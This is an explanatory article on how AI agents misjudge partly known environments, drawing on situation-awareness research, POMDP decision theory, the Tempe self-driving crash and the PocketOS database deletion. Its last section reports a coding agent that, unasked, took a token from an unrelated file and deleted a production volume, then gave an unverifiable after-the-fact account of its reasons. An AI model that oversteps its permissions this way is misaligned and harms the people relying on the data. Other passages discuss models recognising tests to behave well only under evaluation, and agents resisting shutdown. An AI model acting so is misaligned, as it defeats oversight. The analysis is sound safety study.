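# Situation awareness and environment restriction for AI agents in partly known environments

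## What it means for an agent to understand its situation

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and carries them out over several steps. Many current agents are language models with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's accounts. Because these agents act as well as answer questions, they can do damage if they misunderstand what they are working on, even when their goal is harmless and their reasoning is sound.

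An online shop keeps two copies of its customer database: *staging*, where engineers try out changes, and *production*, the live copy that takes orders. An engineer asks an agent to clear old test records out of staging. The agent finds a settings file, uses the address and password in it to connect to a database, and prepares a command to delete every customer who has not ordered anything this year. The command would be routine cleanup if the agent has connected to staging but would delete real people's accounts if it has connected to production, even though the command and the reasoning behind it are the same.

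### Agents and partly known environments

The environment is everything an agent can observe or affect, from files and accounts to networks, people and physical surroundings. Observations are what comes back from it: a directory listing, an error message, a camera image. Actions are what the agent does in it, and they include looking things up. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, set out the cycle in a form that fits most language-model agents. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ on the basis of its context $c_t$. The context begins as nothing more than the task $\tau$, as the user worded it, and every step adds the action and the observation $o_t$ that followed it:

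$$c_0 = \tau, \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The agent's only information is this record and what the model retains from training. Jiang and colleagues single out *write* actions, which change the environment and are typically irreversible. The delete command is a write action, unlike reading the settings file, so anything that might reveal that the database is the wrong one has to be in the record before the agent issues the command.

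The environment also changes by itself. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates controllable actions, which the agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, which the environment performs regardless of the agent's choices. If a colleague edits the settings file halfway through the job, the agent's earlier observation of that file is no longer accurate.

An agent's access to its situation depends on whether the environment is fully observable and whether it is known. The lecture slides *Tasks & Agent Types* (Blair, 2018) call an environment fully observable when what the agent perceives contains all the relevant information, and known when the agent has the rules by which the environment works. Chess is both. In poker, the rules are known but the other players' cards are hidden. An unfamiliar program can be fully observable but not known, if every button is visible but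 nothing indicates what one of them does. Blair's definitions concern only the agent, but what its designers know also matters for safety. In a partly known environment, some features that affect the outcome of actions are unknown to the agent, its designers or both. Most older company computer systems are partly known in this sense.

### Three gaps

The agent in the database job may not know which server is behind the address, because nothing it has read identifies the server and it has not checked. At best, it can assign probabilities to the possible servers, and these probabilities are its *belief state*. Often the agent could easily find the missing fact. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent told to delete a payment card across a user's apps. It deletes the card in one app and assumes, without checking, that no other app stores one.

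An agent can also fail by misreading or overlooking a fact that is already in the record. Suppose a settings file is labeled "staging" at the top but contains the production server's address forty lines further down. An agent that has read both lines may still go by the label, and rereading the file will not help unless something makes it connect the two.

The last gap is in the designers' knowledge. *Designing Agents*, a section of an online textbook, distinguishes the knowledge in an agent from the knowledge in its designer. Its extreme case is the thermostat, which works well in the setting it was made for because its designer did the thinking in advance, but is useless anywhere else. The designers of the database agent might assume that a staging settings file opens staging, when someone pointed the file at production last month to chase a bug and forgot to change it back. Designers who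 never considered this probably won't have given the agent a command for identifying the server, told it to check, or tested it on a mislabelled file, which leaves the agent less able to fill the gaps in its own knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues studied how often an agent lacks the information it needs and how often it overlooks information it has. They took 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks, all by an agent running on GPT-5-mini, and checked whether the information needed for the failed write was in the context when the agent issued the write. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the information was missing in 8 runs and present but overlooked in 20. On AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, it was missing in 11 and overlooked in 10. These proportions are rough because the samples are small, the runs all used one modest model, and another AI model did the labelling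 for AppWorld. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that agents fail only because they lack information.

### Endsley's three levels

Research on pilots describes a correct picture in more detail. In 1988 Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the elements of an environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Endsley and Jones illustrate each level with examples from the cockpit in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (1997), a report for the US Air Force.

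*Perception* means detecting the relevant elements and their condition. A pilot needs to perceive other aircraft, mountains and warning lights, while the database agent needs to perceive the server's address, the number of records and the time of the latest order. Which elements are relevant depends on the task, so an agent that only had to count records would not need all of these.

*Comprehension* is combining the elements and understanding what they mean for one's goals. A pilot sees several enemy aircraft in a certain arrangement and recognises what they are probably trying to do. The database agent sees that the latest order came in four seconds ago and should conclude that customers are using this database, so it is the wrong one for the task. Endsley and Jones remark that a novice may perceive as much as an expert but comprehend far less. An agent falls short in the same way if it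 prints the time of the latest order and carries on without drawing that conclusion.

*Projection* means anticipating what will happen next. The pilot works out how the attack is likely to come, which gives more time to choose a response. The agent should foresee that the deletion will also remove the customers' linked orders, that the backup server will copy the deletion within seconds, and that tomorrow's deliveries will have no addresses. It needs projection even when it is working on the right database, because a colleague may be relying on those test records this afternoon.

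Endsley and Jones report that a review of US airliner accidents involving pilot error attributed 31% of them to poor situation awareness caused by attention problems in acquiring data. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a later analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. Critics object that this analysis left out studies without positive results, so it cannot show how often awareness predicts performance. The reasoning can also become circular, when poor awareness is used to explain an operator's wrong action and that action is the only evidence of poor awareness. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *AI Awareness*, a review of the research on machines. Evaluators can avoid this circularity by writing down which facts a job requires before anyone sees how the job went.

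Engineers have begun to apply the three levels to machines. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) does so for humanoid robots, and *Governing the Transition to Action* uses Endsley's model to derive ten requirements for language-model systems that support air traffic controllers. The human limits on attention and working memory apply less well to a language model, which can take in a thousand lines of settings at once. But Endsley and Jones also stress that experienced people rely on expectations, filling in missing information with default values from earlier situations. This makes them fast and mostly right, but more likely to err when the situation does not match. Language models seem to do something similar.

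### Why information in the context may still go unused

A language model receives its context as one long text, and a sentence in that text may not influence the model's next action. Jiang and colleagues name two conditions that make such oversights more likely. First, the decisive line may lie many steps back. Second, software returns information in its own format, so the relevant fact may sit among dozens of irrelevant fields or be only implied, as when a command returns a success code without stating what changed. Jiang and colleagues also found agents that located a document and then, without opening it, wrote code for the layout they assumed it had. They attribute this to agents falling back on expectations probably shaped by training on similar instructions.

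*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, either as a file in the working directory or as a documented command. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs and opened or used it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.54% of attempts, but called the command in 0.53%.

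These command counts don't distinguish an agent that failed to notice a planted answer from one that left it alone because using it looked like cheating. The three models in the study were also not among the strongest of late 2026. The differences between test conditions are more informative than the headline figures. With more reasoning before each action, gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench followed up 46% of the solutions it had come across, against 18% at the lowest setting. On a benchmark of software repairs, giving agents a dedicated file editor improved their results but made them less likely to follow up what they had found. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with a purpose-built tool starts using it without exploring its surroundings first. The same habit would be risky in the database job, where an agent with a delete function has less reason to examine the server before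 acting.

An agent can also keep an early guess about its situation despite later evidence against it. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in a grid puzzle with hidden rules, noisy observations and conditions that shifted during play. Some agents committed early to a guess about the rules and failed to adjust after a shift. Similarly, an agent that decides at step two that it is in a staging environment may interpret everything afterwards based on that assumption.

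### The other meaning of situational awareness

In AI safety the same phrase, usually as "situational awareness", often refers instead to a model's knowledge of itself. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) define it by three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it. It can recognise which of those stages it is in. This knowledge is also self-locating, meaning that the model connects it with itself. They explain the last condition with an actor who has lost his memory and reads about his own illness in a newspaper. He learns that the actor needs a daily medicine, but he will not look for it until he realises that he is that actor.

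The concern behind this definition is that a model with harmful aims could recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over, so the test would fail without anyone noticing. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sorts the ability into five levels: identifying oneself as an AI, telling evaluation from deployment, understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour. These levels share only the name with Endsley's, and none of them covers the state of the environment an agent is working in, such as a customer database.

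Measurements do not always separate the two. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Endsley for situational awareness and scores it as the average of four abilities: following causal relations in a text, recognising misuse, planning in a changing environment, and judging whether one is in evaluation or deployment. Two models with quite different strengths could get the same score, so a buyer could not use it to tell which was safer with access to a live server.

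An agent can know about itself without understanding its task environment, and the reverse is also possible. A model may describe its own training accurately, suspect every test, and still delete from the wrong database. The *AI Awareness* review, by contrast, rates autonomous vehicles as highly aware of their surroundings but not self-aware. The review acknowledges that a strict boundary is hard to draw, because an agent's built-in assumptions about where it operates mix facts about itself with facts about its environment. It is still clearer to use *situation awareness* only for the task environment, *self-knowledge* for what an agent knows about itself, and *evaluation awareness* for cases where a model recognises or suspects a test.

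### Whether actions have real effects

The two meanings overlap when an agent has to know whether its actions affect anything real. Developers often test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment separated from real systems so that nothing done inside it has an effect outside. An agent may therefore move from a belief about its own circumstances, that it is being tested, to a belief about the database, that deleting things from it is harmless.

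An agent cannot safely infer whether its actions have real effects from whether it is being tested. A deployed agent may be working on a staging copy, and an agent under test may have a working internet connection that somebody forgot to disable. Mistaking a real system for a practice one is the worse error because it can lead the agent to destroy the system, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some time and leads to a few needless questions.

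Models carry some information about whether they are being tested or used. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity could separate evaluation from deployment in every model examined, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier scoring near 0.7 still makes many errors. Even an agent that recognises a prompt as part of an evaluation has to inspect the server at the other end of a connection to identify it.

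### Two responses

Designers can restrict the agent's environment or improve the agent's awareness of it. Restriction means limiting the agent to platforms, software, data and actions that the designers understand, under stated conditions (its *operating domain*). In the database job, they could issue a password that works only for staging, so that a mislabelled address leads to a refused connection. This works even if the agent never finds out which environment it is in, but the designers have to be right about what the password opens. Improving awareness means getting the agent to seek out the relevant facts and use them before it acts. Jiang and colleagues had a second agent check every write against the environment before it went through, and prompted the main agent to explore first. GPT-5-mini's completion rate on the harder AppWorld tasks rose from 42.0% to 62.6%. Such checks can catch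 situations that no designer foresaw, but more than a third of the harder tasks remained unfinished, which is a reason to keep the restricted password as well.

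## How an incomplete picture of the environment produces a wrong decision

An agent can reason correctly and still choose a harmful action if it starts from the wrong set of possibilities. The standard model for choosing actions when part of the environment is hidden is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it into AI from operations research. The model separates the mistakes an agent can correct by looking from those it cannot.

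### The decision model

A POMDP has six parts:

- $S$, the states the environment could be in.
- $A$, the actions open to the agent.
- $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A loss is a negative reward.
- $\Omega$, the observations the agent might receive.
- $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

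"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. The agent never observes the state itself. It updates its belief state $b$, in which state $s$ has probability $b(s)$, after every action and observation. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write the update as two steps, a prediction and a correction:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

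$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(s'', a, o)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

The prediction step accounts for what may have changed since the last observation. The correction step then raises the probability of states in which the new observation was likely and lowers the rest. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 2% chance that a storage volume (a virtual disk) belongs to production and a 98% chance that it belongs to staging. It reads the volume's log and finds that something wrote to it less than a second ago. Say that a log shows such a recent write 90% of the time on production and 1% of the time on staging. Reading a log changes nothing, so the prediction step leaves the belief alone. The correction step gives production a probability of

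$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.65.$$

One line in a log has made production more likely than staging.

The prediction step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm left it out. Omitting it produces a wrong belief whenever the state can change. An agent makes the same error if it treats the result of an hour-old connection check as certain.

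In this model, every action, including one that only gathers information, has a reward, may change the state and produces an observation, so the agent can compare reading a log with deleting a volume on one scale. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which identifies the correct door 85% of the time. After listening once, the agent has an expected reward of −6.5 for opening the door that seems safe, so it should listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the agent can be 97% sure, and the expected reward for opening rises to about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate,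 the difference must be five.

Language-model agents do not normally keep a belief state of this kind. They act on a text record, and Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that two records supporting the same belief can lead to different actions because they are worded differently. They add a separate program that calculates the probabilities and passes only those to the model. This improved results on the tiger problem and on a simulated network attack. In both tests, however, the program started with the correct list of states and the correct probabilities, which nobody has for an ordinary company's computer system.

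### Staging or production

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to delete a storage volume. The numbers here are invented, but the situation resembles one at a company called PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted live data. Deleting the volume gains 1 if it is a staging volume and loses 10,000 if it is a production volume. The agent estimates a 2% chance that it is a production volume. The agent can also run a check that always identifies the volume correctly, which subtracts 0.05.

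| Choice | If staging (98%) | If production (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 1 | −10,000 | −199.02 |
| Check, then delete only if staging | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.93 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should check first. To get the general rule, write $p$ for the probability of production, $G$ for the gain, $L$ for the loss and $c$ for the cost of the check. Deleting at once is worth $(1-p)G - pL$, and checking first is worth $(1-p)G - c$. The difference is $pL - c$, so checking beats acting at once when

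$$pL > c.$$

The gain cancels out because the agent deletes a staging volume whether or not it checks first. With these numbers, checking is better than deleting without a check whenever the chance of production exceeds 0.05/10,000, or one in 200,000. Checking is also better than doing nothing unless the chance of production is above 95%, when a useful deletion is too unlikely to justify the 0.05.

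Decision theorists call the benefit of the check the *value of information*. *Value of Information* (2026) traces the concept to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and applies it to the questions an agent might ask its user. The agent should ask when the expected improvement in its final action outweighs the burden of asking. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) derives a related condition for agents whose plans have run into trouble. Diagnosing the problem has value only if the agent assigns some probability to states on both sides of the point where its decision would change. Even a very uncertain agent gains nothing by investigating questions whose answers would not change what it does.

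Real checks are rarely perfect, and even a small error rate matters when the loss is so large. Suppose the check reports production as staging 1% of the time and never makes the opposite mistake. After a reading of "staging", the chance of production is only about 0.02%, but with a loss of 10,000 the expected loss is about 2. This exceeds the gain of 1, so the agent still should not delete. Checking once and then deleting on a "staging" reading would be worth −1.07 overall. Running a second check whenever the first reads "staging" raises the value to about 0.86, provided the two checks fail independently, which they would not if both read the same mislabelled settings file.

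The least reliable number in this calculation is $p$. Designers can estimate how much harm losing a database would do and how long a check takes, but an agent's 2% may be little more than a guess. The rule works even with a poor guess, because checking would still be about as good as deleting at once if the true chance were thousands of times smaller than 2%. But if the agent sets $p$ to zero, the rule favors deleting without a check, however large the loss would be.

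### When the agent gives production no chance at all

If the agent rules out production by setting $p$ to zero, deleting at once appears to be worth 1 and checking first 0.95, so it deletes. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption has removed the only reason to check. If the volume is production after all, the actual result is a loss of 10,000.

Later evidence cannot repair the belief. When the agent finds the recent write in the log, the update gives

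$$\frac{0 \times 0.9}{0 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.01} = 0,$$

and the agent concludes that this is a staging volume that happens to be busy. Any other observation will have the same result, since the update multiplies the old probability by something and the old probability is zero. The one exception is an observation that is impossible on staging too. The denominator is then zero and the formula has no answer, which at least tells whoever runs the program that the model is wrong.

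For this reason the statistician Dennis Lindley advised keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically true or false. Unlike zero, even a tiny probability can rise with new evidence. An agent that initially gives production a one-in-a-million chance will see no point in checking, because that is below the threshold of one in 200,000. Once it reads the log, the probability rises about ninetyfold, to roughly one in 11,000, and a check becomes worthwhile.

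A language model that sticks to an early guess, as some of the agents in the grid puzzle did, can behave as though it had assigned zero probability to the alternatives, even though it does not store a table with a zero in it. This may be easier to reverse than a true zero, because a user who asks whether the environment could be production puts that possibility back into the context.

There is some evidence that telling a model how likely each possibility is changes what it does. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contained a prize. The model could commit to a box or first open boxes to check them, but each check reduced the prize's value. It followed the optimal policy in 94% of cases when the prompt stated the probability for each box, and in 23% when the prompt did not. Much of that gap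 is unsurprising, because nobody can reliably play optimally without knowing the odds. But the same model managed only 20% when it was given the probabilities and not allowed to reason before answering, so it needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason about them.

### States missing from the model

Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Giving production a zero probability violates that assumption mildly, because production is still on the agent's list of states and somebody can fix the error by changing one number. If the true state is missing from the list, somebody has to add it and specify what it looks like, how actions affect it and how much it matters.

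Suppose the staging server and the production server use the same volume. The agent's list contains "staging volume" and "production volume" but nothing for a shared one. The agent runs its perfect check and finds that the staging server uses the volume. It becomes certain that the volume is staging, deletes it and takes down production. The check was perfect only at telling the two listed states apart. Because the update can assign probability only to listed states, evidence from an unlisted state makes some listed state look more likely, and an agent that checks more may become more confident in the wrong answer.

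*MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) studies decision makers who do not know all the states or actions, such as someone who buys insurance without being aware of everything that could happen, or a video-game player who does not know all the moves. Not knowing about an action can also lead to a less safe choice. If an agent that needs to free space doesn't know it can take a snapshot of a volume, it will compare deleting the volume with doing nothing and overlook the much safer option of taking a snapshot before deleting it.

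An agent can also extend its own list. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes a learner that adds unforeseen states and actions to its model, and that eventually found optimal policies in simulated problems with around a million states. But learning from experience works only where the agent and everything around it can survive its mistakes. If an agent discovers that a volume is shared by deleting it, it learns this too late to prevent the damage.

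### Why designers leave possibilities out

The agent's list of states comes largely from its designers, its training data, or both. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons why this list tends to be incomplete: side effects are hard to foresee; developers deploy systems in places that differ from where they tested them; and people's preferences vary between individuals and cultures, so a designer may not know that something matters. One of the paper's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a possibility its designers apparently had not considered.

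Designers sometimes deliberately leave unlikely outcomes out of a planner's model, because a planner that considers every possible outcome of every action may take too long to be useful. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) studies the risk that the agent then meets an outcome it did not plan for and has to stop and replan where stopping is dangerous. Using the full model would reduce this risk but make planning slower.

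An agent can make a wrong decision even when it has the right goal. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Users wanted the cars to avoid hitting obstacles, but the cars lacked the information that birds will move if a car edges forward. The developers later added this information.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes a way for an agent to allow for what its designer did not think of. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that produces this behaviour on her training map. She does not think of lava, so she never considers what value the function should give it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through lava.

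Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. Let $w^*$ be the weights that describe her true preferences, $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

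$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ describes a route $\xi$ by its features, such as how much grass it crosses, $\pi$ is the robot's choice of route, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$. The training map has no lava, so every route on it has a lava count of zero and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward function. It then plans for the worst case among the weights that remain plausible. Some of these penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

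The method worked reliably on small grid maps where the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava. It also helped when the robot had only raw readings and nobody had defined a category for lava. Results were worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because it must assign lava to one of those categories and sometimes labels it as the target.

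In the deletion example, Alice corresponds to an engineer who writes "remove unused volumes" and tests the instruction only on staging. Her instruction is weak evidence of what she would want done with a production volume. An agent that knew where she had tested it could infer this and refrain from deleting a production volume.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge two limits of inverse reward design. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs the true preferences, or something close to them, to be among the possibilities it considers. If the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no simple weighting of those values would capture what Alice wants. Designers therefore have to foresee which features the agent needs to describe a hazard, rather than each hazard itself. Providing a rich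 set of features is easier than listing every hazard, but an agent that records no feature distinguishing a shared volume from a staging volume will still delete the shared one.

The other remedies that Saisubramanian and colleagues review have similar limits. Designers can penalise the agent for changing its surroundings, but only for changes that its state representation records. They can have it ask a person before altering any feature whose importance is uncertain, but someone must first mark the feature as uncertain. Training on human feedback can teach the agent about effects it did not know were bad, but it is slow, and the feedback may come after the damage. Another approach depends less on what the agent represents. A person rearranges the surroundings so that the agent's ordinary behaviour does no harm, for example by rolling up a rug before the robot comes through. That works only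 where somebody can change the environment and knows what to move. Saisubramanian and colleagues leave partly observable settings as an open problem. If an agent learns that it has caused harm but isn't sure what state it was in, it has to attach the lesson to a belief about its state, and it may attach contradictory lessons to the same belief.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software did in the seconds before the crash.

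Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two, and 2.6 seconds before impact classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was not at a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

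A second design choice made this worse. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It alternately predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, either of which would have kept her out of the car's way. In terms of the decision model, the software repeatedly discarded its belief state and started again from assumptions about what a vehicle or a bicycle normally does.

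The NTSB notes that the software could use a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross mid-road, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The software did not make that classification, so it could not predict the crossing in this way.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, as designed, to verify the hazard and give the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. By the end of that second, the car could not avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Within those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 40 metres to stop, and there had been ample room when the radar first detected the woman.

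Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's assessment of its own repair, but it fits the timeline and suggests that the existing sensors gave enough information for a better model.

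The omission was one of several causes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to disable the Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. Developers expect a test vehicle's model to be incomplete, but Uber relied mainly on one operator, who was distracted, to protect against whatever the model lacked.

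### Whether caution is enough

One objection is that a properly cautious agent would avoid these errors by checking when in doubt and leaving alone what it does not understand. The deletion example partly supports this. When a check takes little effort and the possible loss is huge, checking is worthwhile at almost any probability of loss, so "always check before deleting" is close to the best policy. An agent can follow that rule without estimating probabilities, so the rule still works when the agent has wrongly ruled production out. For irreversible actions with one well-known danger, a fixed rule is probably better than relying on the agent's judgement.

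However, a rule has to specify what to check. The agent with the shared volume followed its rule and still deleted production. Designers could add a check for shared volumes, then one for backups stored on the same disk, then one for scheduled jobs that need the data, but each check covers only a danger that somebody has thought of. Each check also reduces the gain from deleting a staging volume by 0.05, so twenty checks use up the entire gain.

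*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) includes two runs in which an agent could pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. Without extra training, the agent found the best option, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections but went on to inspect all 14, paid 134 and finished with −40.71. After training, it stopped at eight inspections, paid 27, chose the same option and finished with 66.29. This pair was chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often agents overcheck. In a task that required working out a file's format, Ding and colleagues found that agents always tested the format before running any code, however the relative costs changed, and that training on the task did not break the habit. Supplying estimated probabilities during training did break it, but average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, so overchecking had reduced reward only slightly in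 that task.

Caution based on an agent's own uncertainty can fail because that uncertainty comes from the same model that may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this problem in agents that are supposed to accept being shut down because they are unsure what people want. Such an agent defers as long as it thinks the person giving the order may know better. Carey constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the agent's reason to defer, so it stops deferring in just the cases where its model is wrong. He suggests looking for designs that rely on, for example, the correctness of one small verified module rather than an entire set of probabilities and rewards.

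Designers could try to account for what they have not foreseen by reserving some probability, $q$, for a disaster that is not on the list. Suppose that this disaster would also mean a loss of 10,000. After a clean check for production, deleting is then worth about $(1-q) - 10{,}000q$, which is positive only if $q$ is below roughly one in 10,000. If the designers set $q$ at 0.1%, the agent will refuse every deletion, including the safe ones, and if they set it at 0.001%, the agent will go ahead every time. The agent cannot use its checks to raise $q$ when a deletion is dangerous or lower it when a deletion is safe, because nobody has specified what the unlisted disaster would look like. For the reserve to be useful, the agent needs some way of noticing that its observations do not fit any state it knows. Otherwise, designers can reduce the loss. If the storage system keeps deleted volumes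 for a week, so that a mistaken deletion loses 5 instead of 10,000, deleting is better than doing nothing as long as the chance of unforeseen trouble is below one in six.

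## Mistaken assumptions in the failures of coding and computer-use agents

On 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses. Its founder and its hosting provider both published accounts, so the agent's mistake can be separated from the conditions that turned it into a disaster.

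### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it found that its login details didn't match the ones the system expected. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

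To delete a volume, the agent needed a token, which works as a password for programs that send commands to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send a single command with the volume's identification number, and Railway deleted the volume nine seconds later without asking for confirmation.

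The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses no longer had any record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

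Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article on Railway's blog, that PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane's description of three months of lost data was accurate when he wrote it but does not describe the final outcome.

### Belief, permission and design

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. If this is right, the agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, which it could have corrected by looking up the volume. Or the volume may have served both environments, like the shared volume in the earlier example, in which case a lookup could have misled the agent. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab establishes which happened. The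 agent also seems to have assumed that deleting a volume would fix a login problem, and neither account gives a reason to expect that.

The agent had more permissions than its task required. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Crane writes that he would never have stored it if he had known this. He also claims that every Railway token has this power. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. But he describes the narrower tokens by how much of an account they reach, and does not mention one that could manage domains without deleting volumes, which is what Crane needed. If the volume belonged only to production,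 a token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent believed.

Railway's design then made the deletion hard to undo. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the agent's command made the backups look unavailable on the website. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to commands from programs and also delays deleting the backups.

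Both writers have an interest in how readers apportion the blame. Crane was angry and had customers to answer to, while Abdelwahab was defending his employer's product. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. The undisputed facts partly support him, because several people, as well as the agent, misunderstood the environment. Crane did not know what his token could do. According to Crane, when Railway's chief executive heard about the deletion, he replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". This is the designers' gap in knowledge of a partly known environment, and here it extended to the head of the company that built the environment.

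### The agent's account of its own reasons

The agent's answer, which Crane calls a confession and many readers took as one, is better treated as text that the model generated after the event. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, its context already contained the outcome and the rules it was supposed to follow. A language model can write a plausible explanation from that material even if the explanation does not match what led it to send the command. The model has no record of its reasons unless it wrote them down at the time.

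The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, which could be checked against a log of its actions. Its statement "I guessed" cannot be checked this way, because an agent that wrongly expected the deletion to stay within staging would leave the same log as an agent that had formed no expectation about staging.

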